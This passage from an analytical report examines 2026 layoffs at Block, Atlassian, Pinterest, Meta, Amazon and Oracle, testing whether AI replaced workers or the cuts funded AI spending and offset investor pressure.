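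The layoff probably contributed more than $100 million, because other spending rose. Baller Alert reports that Block expects the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Without that saving, and with the same gross profit, adjusted operating income would have risen by 45% to 51%. It rose by 46% in the last quarter before the layoff. On these figures, the smaller payroll accounts for about half of the 92% rise, and roughly all of the difference between that rise and the earlier 46%.

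Spending on product development, much of which goes on engineers, fell by only 11%, to $636 million, 商傳媒 reported. That is a small drop if engineers left at the same rate as everyone else. Block may have spent some of the savings on AI tools or higher pay, or it may have kept more of its engineers. If it kept more of them, the deepest cuts fell on the jobs for which it had offered no productivity figures.

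Block kept growing for three quarters after cutting 4,000 jobs, which refutes the prediction that losing so many people at once would soon make it falter. But the results don't show that AI tools took over the departed employees' work. Profit would also rise if much of that work was unnecessary, if the remaining staff worked longer hours, or if the company put off maintenance. Someone who believed in February that Block had over-hired would have predicted much the same results as Dorsey did.

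A few quarters is also a short time in which to judge a payments company. Block earns most of its money from existing customers, who do not leave as soon as it stops improving a product or answers their questions more slowly. Strong consumer spending also helped its results. It would be more revealing to know what the 4,000 people did, which of those tasks software now performs and which ones nobody does any more.

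### Further cuts in November

On 4 November, the day after its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Business Insider saw the message, according to the entertainment site Baller Alert. Block declined to comment, and the number of people affected is unknown, so the details are less certain than those of the February layoff.

The message named three areas: customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. It referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and to moving employees towards more complex work, but did not mention AI. This was not strictly an AI-attributed layoff, but the message came closer than Dorsey's February letter to identifying work that software had taken over. US employees were eligible for at least seven weeks' severance plus a week for each year of service. Those who signed a separation agreement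 could also receive 90 days' pay without working and three months of health cover, down from six in February.

Dorsey had defended the size of the February cut by arguing that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders. He began another round in November, little more than eight months later. The tools may have improved enough by then to take over more routine work, as he had said they would. But the November round also fits a pattern of job cuts at Block that goes back to January 2024.

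## Atlassian and Pinterest: cutting staff to pay for a shift to AI

Thirteen days after Block's announcement, Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs, saying it wanted to free money for AI and for selling to large organisations. Its explanation was almost the opposite of Block's, as chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes told staff that replacing people with AI was not the company's approach.

Atlassian's sales were growing quickly, but its share price had collapsed amid investors' fears about AI. Pinterest had announced a similar shift of resources in January, under pressure from larger rivals in advertising.

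### How AI can threaten a software company

Atlassian's best-known products are Jira, which teams use to assign and track tasks, and Confluence, which they use to keep shared documents. Customers subscribe to the products, a model known as software as a service (SaaS), and generally pay for each user account, or "seat".

AI agents could reduce those sales in two ways. A customer might cancel its Jira subscription and have agents organise the work or write a simple replacement. Or it might keep Jira but pay for fewer seats, because agents allow it to lay off staff or hire fewer people.

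Neither has to happen before the shares fall, because a share price depends on the profits that investors expect many years ahead. A simple formula for valuing a company is:

value = next year's cash for shareholders ÷ (return investors require − long-run growth)

If investors require a return of 10% a year and expect growth of 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. If they come to expect growth of only 2%, its value halves to 12.5 times that cash flow, although it may still be reporting excellent results.

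Software companies went through something similar in early 2026, in a selloff that traders called the "SaaSpocalypse". According to The Next Web, Atlassian's shares fell about 33% in 2025, then lost more than half their remaining value between January and the week of the layoffs. Together, the two falls cut the share price by about two-thirds in little over 14 months.

AI does not explain all of the fall in Atlassian's share price. By March the shares were more than 84% below their 2021 peak, reached during the pandemic boom in online collaboration tools. The figures imply that they had already lost roughly two-thirds of their peak value before 2026 began.

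Investors also disagreed about how serious the threat was. Google lists analysts' price targets from late June, including $95 from BMO Capital and $295 from Bernstein.

A lower share price puts pressure on managers to cut jobs, though it doesn't force them to, because it takes no cash out of the company. Software companies pay staff partly in shares, and when the price halves, an award worth $100,000 takes twice as many shares, which dilutes existing shareholders more. Investors who have lost faith in distant growth also tend to want profits sooner, and payroll is usually the largest cost that a software company can reduce quickly. Cannon-Brookes alluded to this pressure in his 11 March memo to staff, writing that the bar for a "great" software company had risen on growth, profitability, speed and value creation.

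### What the memo claimed

Cannon-Brookes listed three aims in Atlassian's memo. The company would "self-fund" more investment in AI and enterprise sales, reach sustained profitability sooner, and reorganise its leadership teams to move faster. Only the first aim involves AI, and it also covers enterprise sales.

The second aim would be a reason to cut staff even without AI. Atlassian had not made an annual profit since 2017 under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, which count pay in shares as an expense. In the fiscal year to June 2026, Atlassian (2026) reported operating income of $1,996 million before deducting pay in shares, restructuring charges and the write-down of acquired assets, but only $10 million after deducting them. Pay in shares made up most of the difference, so dismissing employees who receive it brings a GAAP profit closer.

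Cannon-Brookes also raised the question of whether AI was replacing the roles in the memo, writing that Atlassian's approach was "not 'AI replaces people'", but that it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI changed the mix of skills and the number of roles needed in certain areas. He called the change "primarily" a matter of adaptation. *Atlassian to cut roughly 10% jobs in pivot to AI* (Singh, 2026) reported that the company used similarly mild language with investors, telling them it would "rebalance" its resources.

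Cannon-Brookes did claim that AI had made some jobs unnecessary, but he did not name the areas or estimate how many of the 1,600 jobs were affected, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. He was more specific about the people Atlassian had tried to keep, who included strong performers, graduates and staff with transferable skills. Graduates would be a surprising group to protect if AI had mainly taken over the routine work that companies often give to beginners. Their inclusion suggests that Atlassian wanted to change the skills of its workforce at least as much as it wanted to reduce its size.

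### Who lost their jobs

More than 900 of the affected roles were in software research and development, according to The Next Web, which credits the figure to the news site Implicator.ai. That is at least 56% of the total. Since programming is the work that AI tools do best, the figure is consistent with AI replacing developers. But a company that employs many developers and wants to spend more on sales would also cut many of them. Without knowing what share of all staff worked in research and development, we can't tell whether they were cut at a higher rate than their colleagues.

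About 640 of the cuts, or 40%, were in North America, about 480 were in Australia and about 250 were in India. The rest were in Japan, the Philippines, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In Washington state, Atlassian filed a WARN notice, the advance warning of a mass layoff that US law requires from larger employers. It covered 63 workers, mostly remote employees in engineering and data science.

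Departing employees received at least 16 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, part of their annual bonus, and $1,000 towards technology when they returned their laptops. Eligible employees also kept their health cover for six months. The package was subject to consultation with employee representatives in countries where the law requires it.

Atlassian expected the restructuring to cost $225 million to $236 million, including $169 million to $174 million for severance. The rest was for reducing office space.

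Atlassian's technology chief, Rajeev Rajan, also stepped down on 31 March after nearly four years, and the company divided his job between two executives whom it described as "next generation AI talent". Taroon Mandhana, who had led engineering for AI and products, became technology chief for the company's teamwork products. Vikram Rao took the same role for enterprise customers and remained responsible for security and trust. The appointments show Atlassian's priorities, but they don't show whether AI could do the work of the 900 people in research and development.

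In October 2025, however, Cannon-Brookes had predicted on the 20VC podcast that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, and that they would be more efficient. He argued that the creation of technology is "not output-bound". In other words, a company can use its engineers' extra productivity to build more software, because there is so much more worth building.

The five-year forecast, made five months before the layoffs, is evidence against the idea that AI had suddenly made hundreds of Atlassian's engineers unnecessary. The layoffs don't prove the forecast wrong, because Atlassian could still rehire, perhaps with a different mix of skills. Coding agents improved over the winter, and Cannon-Brookes may have changed his mind about them. But Atlassian's share price had also more than halved since January, which probably explains more of the layoffs.

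### Whether Atlassian needed the money

Atlassian's business was growing before it announced the cuts. Its revenue rose 23% to $1,586 million in the quarter to December 2025. In his memo, Cannon-Brookes wrote that revenue from cloud products, the versions that Atlassian hosts for its customers, had grown by more than 25%. More than 600 customers were paying at least $1 million a year, and five million people a month were using its AI assistant, Rovo. Contracted revenue that Atlassian had not yet booked was up by more than 40%. The company reaffirmed its financial forecast for the year on the day it announced the cuts.

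The severance bill comes to about $107,000 for each of the 1,600 jobs, which gives a rough guide to the likely savings. If that represents six months of pay and benefits, the employees had cost about $214,000 a year each, or roughly $340 million a year in total. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because severance depends on length of service and the estimate leaves out pay in shares.

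Over the same fiscal year, Atlassian spent $1.8 billion buying back its own shares, according to its *TEAM Q4 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). That was more than its free cash flow of $1.3 billion, the cash left from operations after spending on property and equipment. About a fifth of the buyback money would have provided as much cash as the estimated payroll savings.

Companies that pay staff in shares often buy some back to avoid diluting other shareholders, but Atlassian bought enough to reduce its share count by about 4%. It could therefore have paid for more AI and more salespeople without the layoffs. The "self-funding" Cannon-Brookes wrote of was a choice to take the money from payroll rather than from share buybacks.

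Atlassian's investment in AI is also a different kind of spending from Meta's or Oracle's. Those companies are building data centres, which count as capital expenditure, or capex, meaning spending on long-lived assets that a company charges against profit over several years. Atlassian spent only about $34 million on property and equipment in the fiscal year. Most of its AI costs are day-to-day expenses, such as specialists' pay and the computing that Rovo uses each time a customer asks it something.

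Some of those expenses show up in Atlassian's forecasts. The company expects a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its products, of 84.5% in the fiscal year to June 2027, down from 87% in the quarter to June 2026. On expected revenue of about $7.4 billion, that 2.5-point difference equals about $185 million.

Atlassian attributes the pressure on its margins to growing use of Rovo and to the cost of hosting more customers in the cloud, so only part of the $185 million is due to AI. Lower staff costs and rising AI costs are still what one would expect if the self-funding explanation is true, but they don't prove it, because nobody can trace the money saved on a salary to a particular computing bill.

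### Sales and hiring after the cuts

In its first results after the layoffs, Atlassian (2026) reported that revenue rose 32% in the quarter to March. Growth remained strong through the quarter to September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on the year | Growth in cloud revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $1,586 million | 23% | 26% | Atlassian |
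| March 2026 | $1,787 million | 32% | 29% | Atlassian |
| June 2026 | $1,766 million | 28% | 31% | Atlassian |
| September 2026 | about $1,770 million | about 24% | 31% | 24/7 Wall St. |

Cloud revenue is a better guide to demand than total revenue because Atlassian is retiring Data Center, the version of its software that customers run on their own servers. The retirement has led Atlassian to book some revenue earlier than it otherwise would have, which will slow total revenue growth in fiscal 2027.

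Atlassian attributed the faster cloud growth partly to customers adding seats in Jira and Confluence. Investors had feared nearly the opposite in the winter, since a loss of seats would be one of the first signs that AI agents were making the products obsolete.

The company also offered evidence that agents bring it business. More than a million people a month were using its tools for connecting outside agents to data held in its products, and 98% of those using the main tool also opened Jira themselves in the same month. But the 98% figure excludes any customer who had replaced Jira with an agent and left Atlassian altogether. Atlassian also expects cloud growth to slow to about 25.5% in the current fiscal year, so the threat may only be delayed.

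Atlassian's shares rose by as much as 39% after the August results, according to Dina (2026), in *Atlassian defies the 'SaaSpocalypse' with a 39% surge*, and Cannon-Brookes announced plans to buy up to $250 million of them himself. The shares fell 17.6% in November, according to StockStory's *Atlassian’s (NASDAQ:TEAM) Q3 CY2026* (2026). Atlassian had forecast revenue growth of only about 13.75% for the full fiscal year.

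Profits improved as well. Atlassian made an operating loss of about $54 million in the March quarter, or 3% of revenue. Most of the restructuring charges fell in that quarter and came to more than twice the loss, so without them it would have made an operating profit. In the June quarter it earned $211 million, up from a loss of $28 million a year earlier. If the layoffs saved $340 million a year, or $85 million a quarter, they account for roughly a third of that $239 million improvement. The company was still profitable in the September quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *Atlassian Swings To Q3 Profit As Revenue Jumps* (2026).

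As with Block, good results soon after a layoff don't show that AI took over the former employees' work, especially since a software company needs very little extra labour to sell another subscription to a finished product.

Atlassian gave two staffing reasons for its higher June margin: lower employment costs after the restructuring and slower hiring. The figure of 1,600 doesn't include jobs that Atlassian would otherwise have advertised, which are comparable to the roles Meta left unfilled. The workforce could still have grown since March, so slower hiring doesn't show whether Cannon-Brookes is on course to employ more engineers by 2030.

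If investors' fears caused the layoffs, Atlassian cut jobs in response to damage that its sales had not suffered. The size of the layoffs would then depend on how worried investors were in March rather than on what AI tools could do at the time.

### Pinterest's shift towards AI roles

Pinterest, a social media company where users search for and collect images, planned to cut up to 780 jobs and give up some office space. It expected the restructuring to cost $35 million to $45 million and to finish around the end of September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut ‘Less Than 15%’ of Staff Amid AI Push*.

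Pinterest gave three purposes for the restructuring in its regulatory filing, according to TechYes' *Pinterest layoffs cuts 15 percent ai transformation*. It would move resources to "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution", prioritize AI-powered products, and speed up changes to how it sells advertising.

The third purpose need not involve AI. The first two describe what Pinterest wanted to spend money on and don't suggest that AI could do the work of the people leaving. Even "AI adoption" refers to work for the people who would stay or join.

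Pinterest's problem also differed from Atlassian's. Pinterest earns its money from advertising, not from subscriptions that an agent might replace, and it competes for advertisers' budgets with TikTok and with Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Better AI could help it recommend images and place advertisements, so it faced the familiar risk of losing advertisers to rivals with better technology. The plan did not persuade investors. The shares fell 9.61% on the day, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest cuts 780 jobs while investors question the AI pivot strategy* (2026).

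The company had been hiring quickly until shortly before the cuts. Its full-time staff grew 12% in nine months, from 4,666 at the end of 2024 to 5,205 in September 2025. Cutting 780 people would leave about 4,425, or 5% fewer than at the end of 2024, so most of the layoff would reverse those nine months of growth.

Pinterest may have hired people it turned out not to need, or it may have wanted different skills by January. If it fills a few hundred AI roles, the net job loss will be much smaller than the layoff, although most of the new jobs will go to other people.

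Pinterest's employees seem to have wanted more information than the company gave them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool* that the company fired two people who had created a tool for tracking the layoffs. He took the episode as a sign that power had shifted from employees back to employers. A record of which teams lost people would help show whether the cuts fell on work that AI can do or on the work Pinterest considered least important.

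Both companies named AI as a reason for their layoffs, so a count of AI-attributed layoffs could include all of their cuts, up to about 2,380 jobs. Pinterest did not say that AI was replacing any of the workers it cut, and Cannon-Brookes said so about only some of Atlassian's cuts, without giving a number.

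## Meta: the reported 20% cut and what followed

Meta cut jobs in January, March and May 2026. In 2025, it made a net profit of $60 billion on revenue of more than $200 billion, according to Quartz (2026). In March, Reuters reported that Meta planned to lay off about twice as many people as it eventually laid off in May. Internal documents that Reuters later saw explain much of the difference.

### The March report

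Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount* (13 March 2026) relies on three unnamed people familiar with the plans. They said layoffs could affect 20% or more of the company, but Meta had not set a date or a final size. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, so 20% would have been about 15,800 people. Two of the sources said top executives had told other senior leaders to start planning how to cut back.

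According to the report, Meta wanted to use savings from the cut to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure, and to prepare for the greater efficiency of employees working with AI. The second motive is based partly on AI replacing workers and partly on expected gains, since a company preparing for a gain doesn't yet have all of it.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the article "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches", without denying that executives were considering the cuts. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already hinted at the second motive publicly in January, when he said he was starting to see a "single very talented person" complete projects that used to require big teams. His remark is anecdotal and doesn't show how many projects had changed in this way.

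Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, warned clients that other companies would rush to follow if Meta succeeded in redesigning itself around AI, according to Roytburg (2026).

### Cuts in the metaverse division

Meta had begun the year's layoffs in Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division. In January it cut 10% to 15% of the division's staff and closed several studios that made virtual-reality games. Reality Labs was central to Zuckerberg's earlier bet on the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds. Meta (2026) reported that the division still lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, on revenue of $431 million.

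A company might well shrink a division like that even without AI, so these job losses fit a failed product better than any of the AI explanations. But AI did give Meta another use for the money. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company said in October it would move investment from Reality Labs to AI. Competition for funds may have made the January cuts larger or earlier.

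Meta cut about 700 more jobs in March, across at least five divisions. By mid-April, the year's layoffs had also affected its sales and recruiting teams, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026). The recruiting cuts weren't necessarily due to AI, since a company that plans to hire less needs fewer recruiters.

### A plan for two waves

On 17 April, Reuters reported that Meta would lay off 10% of its staff in late May and planned further cuts for the second half of the year. Meta declined to comment. Six days later, its head of human resources, Janelle Gale, announced the 10% cut in the memo that OPB covered, citing efficiency and the need to offset other investments.

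In August, the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) described Project OT, short for "Organisation Transformation", a plan that Zuckerberg and his deputies drew up at a retreat in Hawaii in January. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would oversee it. Two people familiar with the project said that executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. The layoffs were to come in two waves, in May and November.

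On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second wave in November. If the second had been about as large as the first, the total would have come to the 20% that Reuters reported in March. The equal split is a guess, but the March report now looks like a fair account of a plan that Meta abandoned halfway.

Meta confirmed much of this. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company described Project OT as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priority areas. It acknowledged that the most drastic scenarios would have cut some teams by up to 60%, but said it had always considered redeploying people as well as laying them off, and had excluded several major units. It also denied ever intending to cut 60% of the whole workforce, which Reuters had not alleged.

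How far Meta fell short of 20% also depends on which changes are counted. According to *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring* (Ziyauddin, 2026), Meta laid off about 8,000 people, left 6,000 roles unfilled, and moved about 7,000 employees to different roles.

| | People or roles | Share of staff at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible layoffs, as reported in March | 15,800 or more | 20% or more |
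| Project OT cuts, as one HR executive projected them | about 19,700 or more | about 25% or more |
| May layoffs | about 8,000 | 10% |
| May layoffs plus unfilled roles | about 14,000 | 18% |
| May layoffs plus changes of role | about 15,000 | 19% |

The last row probably explains why *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) said in June that the overhaul would affect about 20% of employees. That figure does not confirm the March report of layoffs, because nearly half of the employees included in the 20% kept a job at Meta.

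Meta's workforce shrank by about 14% in the first half of 2026. The company reported 75,472 employees on 30 June, but that number still included about 8,000 people it had laid off. Without them, it had about 67,500. The rest of the decline, about 3,400 people, was the net result of the earlier cuts, resignations, dismissals and new hiring.

### Reassignments and second thoughts

Zuckerberg tried to reassure the remaining staff on the day of the layoffs. "We do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year," he wrote in a memo quoted by Hoodline (2026). This did not rule out cuts in a single division or country.

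In June he told employees that Meta had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce around AI and would "almost certainly make more". Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026) reported that managers were by then looking for new roles for employees Meta had reassigned to train AI models. Meta later let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

Meta had required tracking software on its US staff's devices to record keystrokes and mouse movements for training AI agents, and many employees had come to believe they were training their own replacements. Meta paused the programme after the layoffs. In its internal survey, the share of staff with a favourable view fell from 74% to 55%.

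Meta kept part of the new structure. By June, at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had replaced groups of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder". One manager oversees 30 to 50 builders, so the design removes middle managers as well as specialists.

Meta also continued to pay heavily for AI researchers. Reuters reported in March that some of its offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars over four years. Share-based pay across the company rose by 58% in the year to the second quarter, to $7.7 billion, even though reported headcount fell by 1%. Researchers' packages are unlikely to account for all of that rise.

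At a meeting in early July, Zuckerberg told employees what he thought had gone wrong. Reuters heard a recording, according to The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026). Zuckerberg said the progress of AI agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He said that when executives planned the restructuring in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and worried that Meta would adapt too slowly.

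Zuckerberg said Meta's bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet" and predicted that agents would improve within three to six months, or by January 2027 at the latest. Marneedi (2026) quotes these remarks under the title *Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective*, which goes further than what he said.

In November, the month set for the second wave, La Lettre reported a much smaller reduction. Meta's French subsidiary was completing an agreement under which about 100 of its 300 employees would leave (*Meta France lance un plan de départs*, 2026). The headline of Erculisse's *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France* (2026) uses the French word for dismissal, but the article describes voluntary departures with generous payments. The plan covers only about 0.1% of Meta's worldwide staff, so it doesn't break Zuckerberg's promise. La Lettre linked it to the 10%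 cut announced in April, and it may be the late French part of that cut.

### Whether smaller teams could do the work

Reuters also saw internal figures on what employees were producing with AI. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose by 220% in a year, according to a post by the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, but changes that reached users rose by only 36%. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap among developers on GitHub.

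Meta's headcount was nearly flat over the year to June, so 36% is also a rough estimate of the gain per person. By the arithmetic used earlier (1 − 1/k), Meta could have produced the previous year's volume of changes with 26% fewer people, which is more than enough to cover a 10% layoff. But if a team loses 60% of its members, each remaining person has to produce 150% more to maintain its output, far more than any gain in the figures for finished work.

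Even the 36% figure overstates AI's benefit, because some of the rise may have had other causes and part of the time saved went on repairs. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40% from the previous year, and the time staff spent resolving them rose by 70%. In one failure in June, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts through a new AI tool for customer support, a job that companies often hope to automate. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, they only had to ask the tool to change the email address on an account.

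### Money or smaller teams

The funding explanation for the May layoffs is better supported because it comes from Meta's own memo. The case for smaller teams using AI depends more on Reuters' unnamed sources and unpublished documents. This material includes the timetable for two waves, the HR executive's projection, and talking points for managers to prepare staff for roles that would "evolve" because of AI. Meta's reply in August and Zuckerberg's remarks in July support the general picture but not every detail. Nearly all the inside information comes from Reuters, so the many articles that repeat it are not independent confirmation.

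The cancellation of the second wave suggests that the size of the original plan depended a good deal on what executives expected of AI. Meta's need for money did not ease after May, and the company twice raised the lower end of its 2026 capital expenditure forecast. If the November layoffs had been mainly a way to pay for AI, the case for them would have grown stronger. But the belief that agents could soon do the work had weakened.

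It is not proof, because Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt, and some investors were questioning what the AI spending had achieved. He may have decided that further savings were not worth the damage.

The first wave went ahead the next morning, even though internal data already suggested that the agents were falling short. So Meta did not wait for proof that software could do the jobs. It may have wanted the savings regardless, or the cuts may have been too far along to stop. Self-funding probably explains most of the 8,000 job losses better than substitution does, with expectation as a second cause, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many losses each one explains.

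The 7,000 role changes also make AI's effect on jobs harder to judge. Some of those employees moved to producing training data for Meta's models, so Meta was putting staff time into AI as well as the salaries it saved. Their old teams shrank too, and someone looking only at team sizes could easily conclude that AI had taken over the work.

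## Payroll savings and AI spending at Amazon, Oracle, Google and Meta

Meta told staff that its May layoffs would help offset the cost of other investments, and its largest investment was in AI infrastructure. Amazon and Oracle also cut jobs while building data centres, whereas Google spent nearly as much as Amazon without a company-wide layoff. The likely payroll savings are small relative to the spending at Amazon and Meta, but larger relative to the spending at Oracle, which was also much shorter on cash.

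### Cash now, depreciation later

A company that buys $6 billion of servers needs the cash when it buys them, but the purchase reduces its profit gradually. Accountants spread the price over the servers' useful life and deduct part of it from profit each year, which is called depreciation. If the servers last six years and lose value evenly, depreciation reduces profit by $1 billion a year.

A salary, by contrast, uses cash and reduces profit in the same year. If the company also cuts its payroll by $1 billion a year, the saving offsets the depreciation and profit doesn't change. But in the year of the purchase, the saving covers only $1 billion of the $6 billion bill. The rest has to come from earnings, reserves, lenders or shareholders, and the company recovers it through lower payroll over the next five years.

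For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion, or 13.9% of sales, its highest operating margin ever. Yet over the 12 months to September it had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, 29% more than a year earlier, but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly because of AI. Most of the cost of that equipment will reduce profit only in later years.

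Net income is an even poorer guide to whether Amazon can afford its data centres. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) pointed out in *Amazon postQ* that second-quarter net income included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly related to Amazon's investments. When a stake in another company rises in value, Amazon can't spend the gain on servers unless it sells the stake or borrows against it.

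### What the companies planned to spend

In February, Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Wall Street had expected $160 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon raised the plan to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October, after spending $128 billion in 2025. The total includes warehouse robots and satellites as well as AI. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍's Chinese account of the October earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

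Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026 in its February results. D'Innocenzio reported that Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment topped $51 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to more than $200 billion a year. Meta began the year with a forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion and later raised the lower end twice.

Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figures cover a different period. In June 2025 it expected to spend more than $25 billion over the following 12 months. It spent $55.7 billion, up 162% on the year before, according to Rallies' *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs, Posts Negative $23.7B Free Cash Flow*. After the year ended, TelecomLive's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs as AI push reshapes company* reported that Oracle planned to spend $70 billion.

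### How much the job cuts could save

Amazon has not said how much it saves from the 30,000 corporate job cuts it announced in October 2025 and January 2026. Suppose that each job cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and other expenses. The saving is then:

30,000 × $250,000 = $7.5 billion a year

The payroll saving is 3.75% of the $200 billion Amazon first planned to spend in 2026. If Amazon depreciates the $200 billion evenly over six years, the yearly charge is $33.3 billion, and the saving equals 22.5% of it. Under the revised plan of $220 billion, the shares fall to 3.4% and 20.5%.

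The table repeats the calculation for Meta and Oracle with the same assumed cost per job and the same six years. Meta's spending figure is the midpoint of its first forecast, and Oracle's is what it spent in the year to May 2026.

| | Jobs | Yearly saving | Capital spending | Saving as share of spending | Saving as share of one year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30,000 | $7.5 billion | $200 billion | 3.8% | 22.5% |
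| Meta | 8,000 | $2.0 billion | $125 billion | 1.6% | 10% |
| Oracle | 21,000 | $5.25 billion | $55.7 billion | 9.4% | 57% |

Counting the 6,000 roles that Meta left unfilled would raise its saving to $3.5 billion, still under 3% of its spending. The figure of 21,000 for Oracle is the net fall in its workforce, which reflects the change in its payroll better than a count of layoffs would.

The $250,000 per job is the weakest assumption, especially for Oracle. Oracle sent termination emails to workers in the United States, Canada, India and Mexico, according to The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout*, and pay varies widely between those countries. At $125,000 a job, Oracle would save about $2.6 billion, or less than 5% of its spending. Technology companies also pay staff partly in shares, so some of the saving reduces dilution for shareholders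 and frees little cash for building.

Severance reduces the saving in the first year. Amazon took a $1.8 billion charge for it in the third quarter of 2025, according to Techzine's *Amazon CEO says mass layoffs weren't to cut costs*. That is about $129,000 for each of the 14,000 jobs it cut that October. If the January cuts cost as much per job, the total for both rounds was about $3.9 billion, more than half of the first year's saving. Amazon also gave most of the employees affected in October, and most of the US employees affected in January, 90 days to look for another role inside the company. Anyone who found one stayed on the payroll.

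The six-year life is also a simplification, since a data centre building can last for decades and an AI chip may be out of date in less than six years. More importantly, the 22.5% is the saving as a share of depreciation on only one year's purchases. If Amazon's 2025 spending also lasts six years, it adds $21.3 billion to annual depreciation, and the saving falls to 14% of the total. If Amazon spends $200 billion a year for six years, annual depreciation would reach $200 billion, and the saving from cutting the same 30,000 jobs would again offset less than 4% of it.

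No plausible layoff could pay for Amazon's AI spending. The company has roughly 350,000 corporate employees. At $250,000 each, they cost $87.5 billion a year, less than half of its original 2026 spending plan. The $20 billion it added to the plan in July equals the yearly cost of 80,000 of those employees.

### Amazon's explanations

Amazon's executives have explained the cuts differently depending on the speaker and the audience. In an October 2025 memo, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, presented the cuts as part of chief executive Andy Jassy's effort, announced the year before, to run the company like "the world's largest startup". She also wrote that Amazon was "shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets" and would hire in some areas while cutting in others.

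Shifting resources is close to self-funding, although Galetti did not say what the bets were. WYSU's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) linked the cuts more directly to AI, reporting that Amazon was trying to slim down while AI spending was heavy and investors were pressing it hard to tighten its finances.

Two days after the memo, Jassy attributed the layoffs to culture rather than AI and told investors that they were "not really financially driven". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took him to mean that the laid-off employees were a poor cultural fit.

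The rest of Jassy's answer suggests that he was talking about how Amazon was organised. Duffy's *Amazon says it didn’t cut 14,000 people because of money* reports him saying that as Amazon added people, locations and lines of business, it ended up with many more layers of management, "sometimes without realizing it". When decisions have to pass through several managers, removing some of those managers can speed them up, even without better AI tools. AfroTech reported that the cuts largely affected middle managers, which fits his explanation.

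Galetti wrote in her January memo that many teams had finalised their changes in October, while others had not finished until January. The 30,000 cuts therefore look like one plan that Amazon carried out in two stages, which makes it less likely that improvements in coding agents over the winter caused the second round. She also wrote that announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan".

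In February, after Amazon announced its $200 billion plan, finance chief Brian Olsavsky told investors on a call that the company would "work very hard to offset that with efficiencies and cost reductions". In *Tech CEOs suddenly love blaming AI for mass job cuts. Why?*, Hays treats this as openly linking the spending to the layoffs. However, MarketBeat's summary of the call places what seems to be the same remark in an answer about returns on investment and profit margins at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Efficiencies there could just as easily mean cheaper chips or fuller data centres as fewer employees.

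Amazon made smaller cuts later in the year. It let go fewer than 1,000 white-collar workers in October, mostly in its retail division, according to Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) reported that the company laid off hundreds more on 1 December, mainly in retail, e-commerce and human resources. Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser attributed the December cuts to team structures and did not mention AI.

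| Date | Speaker | Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jassy | Staff | AI will probably shrink the workforce |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti | Staff | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy, resources for the "biggest bets"; AI is a reason to be leaner |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy | Investors | Culture and layers, not money, and not AI "right now" |
| 28 January 2026 | Galetti | Staff | Fewer layers, more ownership, less bureaucracy |
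| February 2026 | Olsavsky | Investors | Efficiencies will help offset the cost of AI investment (not specifically about layoffs) |
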